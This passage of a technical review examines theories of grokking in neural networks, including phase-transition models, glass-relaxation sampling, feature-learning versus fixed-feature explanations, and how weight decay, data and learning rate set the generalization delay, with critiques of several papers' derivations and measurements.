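Rubin and colleagues tested these predictions on 200 networks for each of several sizes. In the standard size, each network had 150 inputs and 700 neurons, trained on 3,000 samples, and had $\sigma_a^2 = 8/700$. The cubic part of the output began to grow near $\sigma^2 = 0.18$, and the change was sharper in larger networks. Inserting these values gives

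$$u = \frac{3{,}000^2 \times 0.0114}{0.18^2\times 150\times 700} \approx 30.2,$$

in agreement with the theory. The measured distribution of overlaps also matched the prediction well before the transition. However, the noise levels listed for these runs are 0.05 apart, so the experiment alone only places the transition somewhere between 0.15 and 0.20.

The networks learned the cubic part from far fewer samples than a fixed kernel would need. A fixed kernel treats all cubic functions of the inputs alike, and with 150 inputs there are more than 500,000 independent ones, so it would need about half a million samples. The finite network first finds the teacher's direction from the linear part and then uses it to learn the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the required number of samples grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^3$. The number of samples enters their equations only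 through the ratio $n/\sigma^2$, so in their theory adding data has the same effect as reducing noise.

The assumption that all neurons follow one distribution is less reliable after the transition. Göring and colleagues tested a similar theory on sparse parity, where the label depended on four of 35 inputs. The theory predicted roughly when feature learning begins but greatly underestimated how much generalization then improves. Only 9 of the trained network's 512 neurons had specialized. Once a few neurons align well, they reduce the error for all the others, which then stay near their starting state. A corrected theory that lets the typical weight size differ between inputs matched the measured errors.

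Having so few specialized neurons also conflicts with an assumption about the kernel. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) notes that adaptive-kernel theories assume the kernel fluctuates only weakly around its average. If nine neurons specialize on average, each independently, their number varies by about a third from one network to the next.

### Modular addition

In the second model, the activation is the square function and the training set contains all $p^2$ pairs. The order parameter $\Phi$ is now the squared strength of one wave in a neuron's weights for both inputs. If $a$ is the fraction of the target still unexplained, then

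$$\frac{S(\Phi)}{p} = \Phi - ua^2\Phi^2 + \frac{g}{3}\Phi^3, \qquad u = \frac{2\sigma_a^2p^2}{N\sigma^4}.$$

The first term comes from weight decay, the second from the error, and the third from an additional penalty of strength $g$. For small $\Phi$ the first term always dominates, so zero remains a minimum however large $u$ becomes. A second minimum can only appear some distance from zero, which makes the transition first-order. The two minima are equally deep when $ua^2 = \sqrt{4g/3}$.

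Rubin and colleagues solved the equations for $p = 401$ and $N = 1{,}000$. The mixed phase begins at $\sigma^2 \approx 0.227$ and ends at about 0.175, and they find that the error falls by about 30% over this range. It falls because the level minima hold $ua^2$ constant. Since $u$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^4$, $a$ must shrink in proportion to $\sigma^2$, which predicts a 23% fall in the error, somewhat less than they report. Either reduction would leave the network far from the near-perfect accuracy that networks reach in ordinary grokking runs.

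The additional penalty is unusual because it grows with the sixth power of the wave strengths. Rubin and colleagues chose it to keep the frequencies separate, and found similar behaviour with a more natural penalty on the sixth powers of the weights. Without a term like this, $S$ would fall without limit as $\Phi$ grows, even with ordinary weight decay, and the most probable weights would be infinite. The critical noise also depends on $g$, so 0.227 is not a prediction for networks trained with weight decay alone. The theory of Göring and colleagues retains a term that penalizes large activations, which would limit the growth of $\Phi$ without an additional penalty.

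In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) prove that, for linear networks with weight decay, linear regression has no phase transition, one hidden layer gives a second-order transition, and two or more give a first-order one. The order depends on how fast the benefit of learning grows when the weights are small. With one linear hidden layer, the benefit grows with the square of the weights, as the penalty does, so the zero solution eventually becomes unstable. With more layers, it grows with a higher power of the weights, so the penalty is larger near zero and the zero solution stays stable. Squared activations have the same effect in a single hidden layer, so a first-order transition in such a network is consistent with the result for linear networks.

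### From equilibrium to training time

These equations predict sudden feature learning as the noise falls, but not a delay in training time or a gap between training and test performance. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over all possible inputs removes this gap. In the modular addition setting, there are no unseen pairs.

They therefore ran a separate experiment with the cubic teacher, using only 600 samples, stronger cubic labels ($\epsilon = -1.2$) and 50 networks of each width. New minima appeared in the distribution of overlaps at widths of 1,400 and 700, but not at 2,800. This is consistent with the formula for $S$, which puts the transition at a width of about 2,500 for these settings. During seven million passes through the data, the test loss of the narrowest networks stayed flat or rose slightly and then dropped sharply, so these networks showed both the transition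 and late generalization. The theory does not predict when the drop occurs.

Neurons could get stuck near zero overlap and take a long time to reach the second minimum if the barrier between them were high enough. In the formula for the first cubic teacher, the barrier is too low at $d = 150$, where a neuron is only about five times less likely to be at the top of the barrier than at zero. At $d = 1{,}500$, with the other settings scaled to match, it would be about nine million times less likely, so neurons could stay stuck for a very long time.

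Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, develop this idea for linear networks with two hidden layers. Weight decay creates metastable states, in which the network has learned only some of the features and a barrier separates it from a better solution. The randomness of small training batches acts like heat, with a temperature proportional to $\eta/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. The time $\tau$ needed to escape should then follow the Arrhenius law from chemistry,

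$$\ln\tau = \text{constant} + \text{barrier}\times\frac{B}{\eta},$$

up to a fixed factor in the last term. In experiments with a fixed batch size and varying learning rates, the law fitted the escape times well ($R^2 = 0.991$). The fitted barrier was about 50 times the lowest one in the exact loss, which Ersoy and Wiesner attribute to the many other directions in weight space.

But they had to trap the networks deliberately in a state with only one feature. A network learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data) from random starting weights, but took about 5,500 from the one-feature state. When they trained a trapped network on 25 samples, the training error fell quickly to a plateau, while the test error stayed higher until about epoch 1,500. The curves resemble grokking, but ordinary grokking runs start from random weights.

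The Arrhenius law also predicts an infinite escape time without batch noise, yet transformers grok even when every step uses the full training set. In the transformer grid of Pracher and colleagues, the delay was inversely proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, whereas the law predicts that it grows exponentially with $1/\eta$. Noise-driven escape may occur in some networks, but it does not explain these delays.

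### The glass-relaxation challenge

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for a barrier directly in a one-layer transformer that groks. They estimated its entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. They used Wang–Landau sampling, which moves through weight space while keeping a running estimate of the entropy. The sampling favors combinations of loss and accuracy that it has visited less often, until it visits all of them about equally.

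The transformer trained on half of each table modulo 67. It grokked $x+y$ and $x^2+y$ but never learned $x^3+xy^2+y$. For the first two tasks, Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy between memorizing and generalizing networks with the same low training loss. The most probable test accuracy also varied continuously with training loss. They conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition.

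Grokking has been compared to the formation of glass. A liquid that cools too fast freezes into a disordered state, then slowly relaxes towards a more stable one. Similarly, ordinary training lowers the loss so quickly that the network memorizes, although generalizing networks occupy far more of the weight space at that loss. In an experiment that held the weight norm at 30, which largely removes grokking, training stayed close to the most probable states throughout.

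They also built an optimizer, WanD, from their sampling method. It largely removed the delay on modular addition while the weight norm rose to about 175. The norm also rose in Kumar and colleagues' network. But WanD and the standard optimizer AdamW both generalized after about 2,000 steps. WanD must therefore have shortened the delay mainly by fitting the training data later, so the result is only weak evidence that it escapes from memorization faster.

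### Do the two studies measure the same thing?

Rubin and colleagues describe the overlap of a single neuron, while Zhang and colleagues describe the test accuracy of a whole network. In the mixed phase, neurons can jump one at a time while the network's output changes gradually. A smooth accuracy curve is therefore compatible with a first-order transition in the neurons.

The choice of training loss as the horizontal axis also matters, because training loss corresponds to energy. When ice melts, the share of liquid water grows steadily with the heat added and jumps only as a function of temperature. A first-order transition like melting should therefore produce a continuous curve when plotted against energy. Rubin and colleagues vary the noise level, which corresponds to temperature.

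The missing entropy dip is stronger evidence, but it is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues measure the volume of all networks with a given loss and accuracy, regardless of whether training can move from one to another, so they could miss a barrier between two groups of networks with similar accuracy. The two studies also use different probabilities for the weights. Rubin and colleagues' barrier comes from competition between weight decay and error reduction. Zhang and colleagues keep each weight within fixed limits and count all values inside them equally, which removes the effect of weight decay.

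Zhang and colleagues write that different architectures and data probably explain the disagreement. Their result is still evidence against barrier crossing as the cause of the delay in transformers, because the network they studied had a real gap between training and test accuracy. It does not refute Rubin and colleagues' equilibrium theory, which concerns other networks and a different quantity.

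### What would mark a first-order transition?

Ziyin and Ueda call a transition first-order if the lowest achievable loss changes slope suddenly as some setting varies. Real networks are finite, so experimenters must look for signs that strengthen with size. Near the transition, the distribution of the order parameter should have two peaks, with a gap between them that deepens in larger systems. Networks should also show hysteresis, switching at one noise level when the noise is slowly lowered and at a different level when it is slowly raised again.

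Rubin and colleagues have evidence of the first sign, since the distribution of overlaps in their networks develops additional peaks that become clearer with size. They trained every network until its history no longer mattered, so their runs couldn't show hysteresis. One could test for hysteresis by starting some networks with aligned neurons and others without, at the same noise level, and measuring how long the two groups stay different. Connecting the transition to grokking would also require showing that the neurons' overlaps jump during the delay in a single training run.

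Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied such tests to transformers on modular addition, with the modulus $p$ as the size of the system. Their order parameter $m$ compares the variance of the hidden activations in their five strongest directions with the variance in all the others, on a logarithmic scale. For each modulus and training fraction, they trained 50 networks from different random starts and computed

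$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

At a true transition, the curves of $U$ for different sizes should cross at one point. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in a broad sweep and 0.42 in a finer one with moduli up to 397. (The similar threshold in the effective theory of embeddings was specific to $p = 10$.) The variation between networks also kept growing with size, and a model in which it grows without limit fitted clearly better than one in which it levels off. This is evidence against a gradual change.

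The results did not settle the order of the transition. In the two largest systems, $U$ had a negative minimum, as expected for a first-order transition, but the distribution of $m$ had one peak instead of the expected two. The single peak seems more informative, because $U$ depends on where $m$ is set to zero. On a logarithmic scale, $m$ is zero when the five directions hold half the variance, and choosing three or ten directions would shift that point. The boundary may also depend on training time. Each run lasted at most 40,000 steps, and networks with less data take longer to grok, so some networks below the boundary might have generalized with more training.

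Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, compared the weights of independently trained networks before and after grokking. This comparison requires first matching neurons across networks, but their matching procedure changed what the networks computed, so they drew no conclusion.

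## Whether the delay requires feature learning

Grokking does not require feature learning, since Xu and colleagues proved that it can occur in ridge regression, where training never changes the features. Their proof leaves open what causes the delay in neural networks, which do change their features. It could come from weights that change slowly while the features stay nearly fixed, as in ridge regression, or from the slow growth of the features themselves.

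In modular addition, a network must learn features to generalize, at least as measured by squared error. Mohamadi and colleagues showed that its initial features capture almost nothing about unseen pairs. But feature learning is not necessarily the slow step. The network could learn useful features early, with most of the delay coming from the removal of weights that memorized the training data. In one run, He and colleagues observed both processes, with weight decay dominating only near the end.

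### What an accuracy threshold can and cannot do

Levi and colleagues attribute the sudden rise in accuracy to the error threshold that defines a correct answer. Their formula for accuracy implies that it climbs from 10% to 90% as the loss falls about 170-fold, which takes $5.1/r$ if the loss decays at a constant rate $r$. For strict thresholds, the delay in their model is $\ln(1/\nu)/r$, where $\nu$ is the smallest eigenvalue. This is $5.9/r$ at a dimension ratio of $\gamma = 0.9$. The rise is therefore not sudden relative to the delay, since it lasts almost as long at $\gamma = 0.9$ and still about half as long at $\gamma = 0.99$.

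In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) fitted S-shaped curves to training and test accuracy in this linear model and in a two-layer network. In both, test accuracy rose more gradually when the delay was longer relative to the fitting time. They suggest that if such curves are universal, a threshold could explain them. The curves are weak evidence for a threshold, because many processes produce S-shaped curves. For the linear model, they also report values of $\gamma$ between 1.003 and 1.1, where the test loss levels off between 0.003 and 0.09, so test accuracy would never rise with their threshold of $10^{-10}$. They probably made an error, either inverting the ratio or leaving out the part of the loss that never decays.

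The test loss shows whether a delay exists without any threshold:

| Model | Features | Test loss after the training data are fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, tanh student and teacher | trained | no separate delay; falls together with the training loss |
| Levi and colleagues, linear regression | fixed | still high; falls ever more slowly |
| Xu and colleagues, ridge regression | fixed | still high; decays over thousands of steps |
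| Kumar and colleagues, quadratic target | trained | peaks, then falls late |
| Mallinar and colleagues, kernel machine | trained | flat at first, then falls |

Only the first row has a delay that depends entirely on the threshold. The other rows include both fixed and trained features, so a delay can be real without feature learning causing it. The shape of the test loss is more informative, because linear regression with noise-free labels and no weight decay cannot produce a plateau followed by a faster fall.

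### Adding inputs to linear models and Gaussian processes

Miller and colleagues produced grokking in linear regression with a contrived task. The model had to decide whether a number $x$ was positive, given $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $\sin(100x)$ as inputs. It trained on two examples. The starting weight was 0.0005 on $x$ and 0.9 on each of the other inputs, and a penalty pulled all the weights towards zero. Averaged over five datasets, test accuracy stayed well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and caught up around epoch 2,000, although not every run reached 100%.

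This supports the fixed-feature side, since the inputs never change. With four weights and two examples, at least two directions are unconstrained, and only the penalty acts on them, as in the ridge regression of Xu and colleagues. Without the penalty, Miller and colleagues saw no grokking in a million epochs. They describe all three added inputs as spurious, but $x^3$ always has the same sign as $x$ and could solve the task on its own.

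Their Gaussian processes are harder to assign to a side. In one experiment, the label was the parity of three bits, and the model also received 37 inputs of random noise. The similarity between two examples was proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac12\sum_i\frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right).$$

Each length scale $\ell_i$ determines how much input $i$ matters, and a very large $\ell_i$ makes the model ignore that input. Training decreased the length scales for the three relevant bits and increased them for the noise inputs, and the model generalized late. The model therefore learned which features to use, even though it contained no neural network, so this experiment is not evidence for grokking with fixed features.

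Miller and colleagues propose that grokking occurs when a model quickly finds a complex solution that fits the data and a penalty then slowly moves it to a simpler one. In support, their Gaussian process classifiers showed no grokking when the training objective lacked the complexity term. But the measured size of that term was not clearly related to grokking, partly because training changes both the model and the standard against which the term measures complexity.

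They also added between 10 and 40 random bits to the inputs of a neural network on six tasks modulo 7. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. Both accounts can explain this trend. Extra inputs raise the dimension ratio, which creates more weakly constrained directions, and they add irrelevant inputs that a feature-learning network must learn to filter out.

### A kernel machine that learns features

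Mallinar and colleagues separated feature learning from the fitting of training data. Their recursive feature machine measures the similarity of two inputs by $k(x,x') = (x^\top Mx')^2$, where the matrix $M$ holds its features. It starts with the identity matrix and repeats two steps:

1. Fit every training example exactly with the current $M$, by solving a system of linear equations.
2. Replace $M$ with the square root of $\frac1n\sum_j J_jJ_j^\top$, where $J_j$ contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to the input at training example $j$.

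The second step strengthens the input directions that affect the predictions most. Neither step uses gradient descent on weights, and the training loss is zero in every iteration.

The machine learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Each input has two blocks of 61 entries, with a single 1 in each block to mark the numbers $a$ and $b$. When $M$ is the identity, $x^\top x'$ counts the numbers that two pairs share in the same position, so an unseen sum resembles only training pairs with the same $a$ or the same $b$. Changing only one of the two numbers always changes the sum, so none of these pairs has the correct answer, which explains why test accuracy starts near zero.

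For addition, $M$ gradually develops a block whose entries $c(a-b')$ depend only on the difference between two numbers modulo 61. The similarity of $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$ then contains

$$\big(c(a-b') + c(a'-b)\big)^2.$$

If the two pairs have the same sum, then $a-b' = a'-b$ and the two terms are equal. Squaring a sum of equal terms gives a larger result on average than squaring a sum of unrelated ones, so pairs with the same answer become more similar. For multiplication and division, the same structure appears after reordering the numbers by their discrete logarithms.

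Test accuracy and test loss hardly changed during the first eight of 30 iterations, then improved sharply. Mallinar and colleagues also checked whether averaging the loss over 61 outputs had hidden earlier progress on the correct answer, but the loss on the correct output alone followed the same curve. This counts against the suggestion that sudden gains are a "mirage" of discontinuous measures, at least over training time. As the amount of training data increased, however, accuracy rose sharply at about 25% of the table while test loss improved gradually.

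The features improved throughout the plateau. Mallinar and colleagues measured how much the entries of the block varied along diagonals where they should be constant, and this variation fell almost linearly for the first ten iterations. They also report that $M$ grew more similar to its final value, but this is weaker evidence because it would happen along almost any path to that value.

The experiment is strong evidence that feature learning is sufficient to cause grokking. It cannot show that feature learning is necessary, because nothing else in the design could cause a delay. If $M$ stayed fixed, every iteration would give the same predictions. The result does show that grokking requires neither gradient descent nor shrinking network weights.

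Mallinar and colleagues also reject the transition from lazy to rich training as a general explanation, since the features in their non-neural model change from the first iteration. This shows that grokking can occur without a lazy phase, but not that neural networks lack one. Their own two-layer networks gave mixed results, with the variation along the diagonals falling early for multiplication and division but only after a delay for addition and subtraction.

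### Why a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) fits both accounts

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* acknowledges that a delay proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ does not show whether the features are fixed or changing. Each step of weight decay removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of an unconstrained weight if the features are fixed, and moves the features by an amount proportional to $\eta\lambda$ if they change.

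Kim's modular-addition network illustrates the problem. Its delay followed this law almost exactly after a correction for momentum. The network had two layers of weights and learned addition modulo 17 from 158 of the 289 possible pairs. In the main run, it fitted the training data after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500.

But the network's features did not stay fixed. At step 2,000 of the main run, Kim identified 3,842 directions in weight space along which the weights could change without affecting any training output. These directions left ample room to change the predictions on unseen pairs. With fixed features, only weight decay would have acted on the weights in these directions, shrinking them by 0.06% per step. The excess test loss fell by 0.045% per step, reasonably close to this prediction, but the weights in these directions shrank several times more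 slowly. The training loss must therefore have started to act on them, which means that the directions that left the training outputs unchanged were no longer the same. Kim attributes this to continued feature learning. The evidence comes from a single random start, but it shows that a network can follow the timing law of a fixed-feature model while its features change.

### Changing the weights or the features directly

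Kim also proposes a test that changes the slow weights without changing the training predictions. At step 3,000, long after the linear model had fit the training data, Kim multiplied the weights in the grokking subspace and their momentum by factors between 0.03 and 30. The training predictions stayed the same to within $3\times10^{-14}$. A tenfold increase postponed the decay of these weights by about 1,100 steps, as predicted.

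The same test would give a precise prediction for a network with fixed features. In Kim's modular-addition network, making these weights ten times smaller should bring generalization forward by about 3,800 steps. Kim did not run the intervention in a network. The result would be harder to interpret there because a network is linear in its weights only locally, so a large change along these directions would also alter the training predictions.

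*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* describes an intervention on the features instead, in which a penalty temporarily pulled the network's NTK towards a teacher's. This cut the time to generalize by about a third. Treated and untreated networks had the same objective once the penalty was removed, so the early change in the NTK had a lasting effect. The experiment tests the direction of this effect but not its size, because the penalty changed many waves at once and the equations describe only one.

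Mallinar and colleagues made a more drastic change by transforming the inputs of a two-layer network with a random matrix that had the constant-diagonal structure described above. Trained on 17.5% of the table, this network reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, with little delay, while a network with ordinary inputs had not reached 100% after 3,000 epochs. This suggests that finding suitable features takes up most of the delay in these networks.

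Neither intervention rules out a fixed-feature explanation, because a model with fixed features would also generalize sooner if given better ones. Like the teacher's NTK, the random matrix supplies information about the task, because it encodes that the numbers form a circle. A useful control would pull the NTK equally far towards a teacher's matrix with the answers randomly renamed. If generalization still came earlier, the benefit would not depend on information about the task.

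A more decisive experiment would hold the NTK fixed once a network has memorized its training data, then continue training with weight decay. If the delay occurs because the weights on existing features change slowly, the network should still generalize at about the usual time. If it never does, the features it had at memorization were not good enough for generalization. The symmetry argument of Mohamadi and colleagues doesn't predict the outcome, because the NTK already depends on the labels by then.

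### How much special settings can teach

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in a position paper, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, that there is little evidence of grokking in practical applications, so an explanation that covers only grokking contributes little to the wider field. They still consider grokking useful for testing and refining broad theories of deep learning.

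Miller and colleagues answer the objection that their linear example is contrived by noting that grokking does not occur under normal circumstances, so a normal setting could not show it. This is a fair defence of the example, but in making it they concede the point about practical relevance. They also suggest that real datasets may contain many irrelevant inputs, in which case practitioners could reduce grokking by changing the starting weights, but all their experiments use synthetic data.

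*A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, which Jeffares co-wrote, gives a better reason to study grokking. Grokking separates fitting the data, learning features and improving on new examples, which happen at the same time in ordinary training. Some of the paper's results also apply beyond grokking. Within the theory's assumptions about the network and its training, the formula for the error that weight decay leaves behind holds for any dataset. But the equations for the later growth of features rely on the waves of modular addition, and all the experiments use that task.

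## What sets the delay and where generalization fails

In nearly every solvable model, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The effects of weight decay, data and starting weights differ between models, and some conditions that only slow generalization in one model prevent it in another. Many of these differences disappear when each regime is considered separately, but a few remain.

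### The predictions side by side

The table gives delays in training steps. For gradient flow, the number of steps is the time divided by $\eta$. "Log" stands for a logarithm of how far the slow quantity has to move.

| Model | What is slow | Delay in steps | More weight decay | More data | Larger starting weights | Generalization never comes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, embeddings | last irregularity in the embeddings | $1/(\eta\nu_3)$, from the start of training | not modelled | shorter | no effect | too few pairs to force even spacing |
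| Levi and colleagues, linear regression | error along the weakest direction in the data | $\frac{1}{4\eta(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2}$ × log | not needed; too much adds error | shorter | slightly longer | $\gamma > 1$ |
| Xu and colleagues, ridge regression | random weights that the data leave free | $\frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}$ × log | shorter | hardly any effect | slightly longer | $\lambda = 0$ |
| Kim, linear models with momentum $\beta$ | the same weights | $\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}$ × log | shorter, up to a limit | no effect on the rate | slightly longer | $\lambda = 0$ |
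| Žunkovič and Ilievski, two balls in $D$ dimensions | weights on irrelevant inputs | $\frac{1}{2\eta(\lambda + 1/(D+2))}$ × log | shorter | success more likely | no effect | the classes touch |
| Beck and colleagues, logistic regression | bias, compared with weights on noise | about $2(1-2\gamma)^{-1.64}/\eta$ in the two-point version near $\gamma = 1/2$ | not modelled | shorter | not derived | $\gamma > 1/2$ |
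| Gning and Dohmatob, feature of strength $\varepsilon$ | weight on the weak feature | $\frac{1}{2\eta\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ × log | longer, then never | shorter | shorter, for the weak feature's weights | $\gamma \ge 1$, or $\lambda$ near $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ or above |
| Kumar and colleagues, quadratic target | alignment of hidden weights with the target | roughly proportional to output scale ÷ $\eta$ | not needed | shorter, above a minimum | longer | very large output scale, or too few samples |
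| Lyu and colleagues; Nishiyama and Imaizumi | size of all the weights | $\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}$ × log | shorter | not in the formula | slightly longer | the late solution does not suit the target |
| Boursier and colleagues, general loss | position among the perfect fits | of order $1/(\eta\lambda)$ | shorter | not modelled | not modelled | the late solution does not suit the target |
| Tian, modular addition | hidden features | of order $1/(\eta\lambda)$ | shorter | keeps wave features available | not derived | too few pairs for wave features |
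| Pracher and colleagues, modular addition | NTK strength along a wave | $\frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}$ × log | shorter, then never | not in the equations | not derived | $\lambda$ is zero or too large |
| Ersoy and Wiesner, batch size $B$ | escape from a partly trained state | $e^{\text{constant}\times B/\eta}$ | creates the barrier | not derived | network must start trapped | no batch noise |

Mohamadi and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues have no row because they derive conditions for learning the right features but no delay.

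### When weight decay is necessary

Without weight decay, the delay is infinite in ridge regression and in Kim's linear models, but several of the other models still generalize late. The difference is whether the training data still affect the slow quantity. In ridge regression, the training loss has no gradient on the leftover random weights, whereas in the regression of Levi and colleagues it has a small gradient on the slowest weights, so the model eventually generalizes if training lasts long enough.

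The loss function matters for the same reason, since cross-entropy, unlike squared loss, always leaves some gradient. Kim says the theory does not explain grokking without explicit weight decay, so the explanation for the million-step run of Power and colleagues has to come from the other group.

### More weight decay can shorten the delay or prevent generalization

Both effects can occur in the same network. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with AdamW, ten runs for each value of $\lambda$:

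| $\lambda$ | Runs that generalized | Average step of generalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

Generalization came six times sooner when $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 1. At $\lambda = 2$, only a few runs generalized, and those took twenty times longer than at $\lambda = 1$.

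Generalization fails for different reasons at the two ends of the weight-decay window. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the runs stopped after 15,000 steps, but a delay proportional to $1/\lambda$ would have needed more than 100,000. The paper attributes the failure to the lack of a gap between the norms before and after generalization, but the squared norm had dropped from 14,686 to 11,877 and was probably still falling when training ended. The lower edge of the window therefore reflects the training budget. At the upper edge, weight decay interferes with fitting the data, as the equations of Pracher and colleagues also predict.

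In Gning and Dohmatob's classifier, by contrast, any amount of weight decay lengthens the delay. Weight decay helps when late generalization consists of removing something, such as random starting weights, and hurts when a useful weight has to grow. It does both in the theories of Tian and of Pracher and colleagues, where weight decay leaves a residual error that drives the growth of features but also shrinks those features. Experiments have not settled which effect dominates in real networks, and weight norms have fallen during late generalization in some experiments and risen in others.

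### Whether more data always shortens the delay

In most of the models that have a critical amount of data, adding data above that amount shortens the delay. Starting from below it, adding data can turn a failure to generalize into late generalization, as happened when Kumar and colleagues went from 50 samples to 120.

Theories in which weight decay alone sets the timescale still conflict with experiment, because they predict that dataset size has almost no effect on the delay, whereas Power and colleagues measured a steep effect.

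A shorter delay also does not necessarily mean faster generalization. In another experiment in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, transformers trained on half of each addition table, and the delay fell from 2,086 steps at $p = 53$ to 585 at $p = 127$. More than half of this decrease came from slower fitting. The time to fit the training data rose from 250 to 1,086 steps, while the time to generalize fell only from 2,336 to 1,671.

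### Kim's measurement on modular addition

The best test of the momentum formula in a nonlinear network is Kim's sweep of 27 settings on addition modulo 17, with three values each of $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The predicted time scale $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$ ranged from 167 to 10,000 steps. When the time to reach 90% test accuracy was plotted against this time scale on logarithmic axes, the slope was 1.01, compared with a predicted 1.

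This confirms the scaling but not the length of the delay. In the main run, the time scale is 1,667 steps, but the network took about 10,500, or 6.3 times as long. In the formula, that factor comes from a logarithm of how far the slow weights must shrink, and Kim cannot calculate it in advance for a network. All the runs used the same random start and training set, and the network began with weights five times the usual size so that it would memorize first. The slope includes only runs that reached 90% within the time allowed, which could hide settings where the law fails.

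### A critical weight norm

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* examines whether networks generalize when their weights shrink to a particular norm. In small networks trained on modular addition with AdamW, the norm at 90% test accuracy was about 63 with weight decay $\lambda = 0.3$, 55 with $\lambda = 1$ and 49 with $\lambda = 3$. It also rose with the modulus $p$, from 42 at $p = 29$ to 67 at $p = 97$, roughly as $p^{0.38}$. The "critical" norm therefore depends on weight decay as well as the task. It is stable across training fractions, but this is less striking than it looks because the norm changes slowly while accuracy jumps, and moving the accuracy threshold from 80% to 95% changed the recorded norm by less than 2%.

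A second experiment held the norm fixed. Once a network had fitted its training data, the experimenters rescaled all its weights after every step so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple of the critical value. These are the median times for $p = 59$ and $\eta = 0.001$:

| Norm held at | Multiple of the critical norm | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
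| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every norm tested, so higher norms in this range delayed generalization but did not prevent it. Each extra 10% of norm roughly doubled the time to generalize, though the growth slowed at the top of the range. No network held at 1.30 generalized before step 20,000, and the group's earlier report, which had a 20,000-step limit, had concluded that holding the norm there prevented generalization.

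The exponential is consistent with the logarithms in the comparison table, which apply when weight decay is free to shrink the weights. When the experimenters rescaled the weights once, by up to 30%, and then let them change freely, the time to generalize stayed within about 15% of normal. A logarithmic law predicts a change of about 260 steps in 4,000.

The result shows that the norm affects the delay but doesn't explain why. Kumar and colleagues' account also predicts a longer delay with a larger norm, because larger weights make a network lazier. The size of the effect depends on the architecture. In a small attention model without normalization layers, each extra 10% of norm multiplied the delay by almost five. Normalization layers rescale the activations, which cancels much of the effect of weight size. With these layers, holding any one group of weights fixed changed the delay by at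 most a factor of two.

### The norm-separation law

The law in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* gives the delay as

$$\text{constant}\times\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}},$$

where $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the squared weight norm when the network has fitted its training data and $V_{\text{post}}$ the squared norm after it generalizes. The paper presents this as a theorem with matching upper and lower bounds. The proof does not hold up, and the data support only a weaker statement.

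The proof assumes that once the training data are fitted, the loss gradient is negligible next to weight decay. But near a perfect fit the two are of the same order, because the gradient cancels the part of weight decay that would spoil the fit. In the earlier example of a model moving along an ellipse of perfect fits, the squared norm fell from 1.96 to 1.81 in the first 1,000 time units, whereas weight decay alone would have cut it to 0.27.

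The main theorem also gets an inequality backwards. It shows that the norm shrinks at no less than a certain speed, which puts an upper limit on the time this takes, but it states a lower limit instead. A separate proof of the lower limit assumes a maximum speed of shrinkage. That assumption is more reasonable, but it bounds the delay only if the model cannot generalize until the norm reaches $V_{\text{post}}$, and the paper's transformers seem to have generalized earlier. At $p = 97$ they generalized 950 steps after fitting their data. In that time weight decay alone could have reduced the squared norm only from 4,297 to 643, still about twice the $V_{\text{post}}$ of 307.

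The measurements do show longer delays where the gap between the norms is larger, with a correlation of 0.91 across seven moduli. But a correlation is not proportionality, and the proportions are well off:

| Comparison | Predicted change in delay or time | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 127$ to $p = 53$ | 1.7 times longer | 3.6 times longer |
| Addition to multiplication, $p = 97$ | 1.2 times longer | 3.5 times longer |
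| $\eta = 0.002$ to $\eta = 0.0001$ | 20 times longer | 119 times longer |

The second row is especially awkward because the paper says the larger norm ratio directly predicts the longer delays on multiplication. The last row uses the total time to generalize. The paper also reports good agreement there ($R^2 = 0.92$), but the fitted line gives negative times at the two largest learning rates.

The paper also errs in reporting that AdamW shrinks the squared norm 1.41 times faster than weight decay alone would. It compares the measured rate of 0.0014 per step with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, which is the rate for the norm. Weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm at twice that rate, 0.002, so the measured shrinkage is actually slower. The predicted delays in the paper's table of moduli match the rate of 0.002, although the text says they use the fitted rate. With the fitted rate, the predicted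 delay at $p = 97$ would be about 1,820 steps instead of 1,322, while the measured delay is 950.

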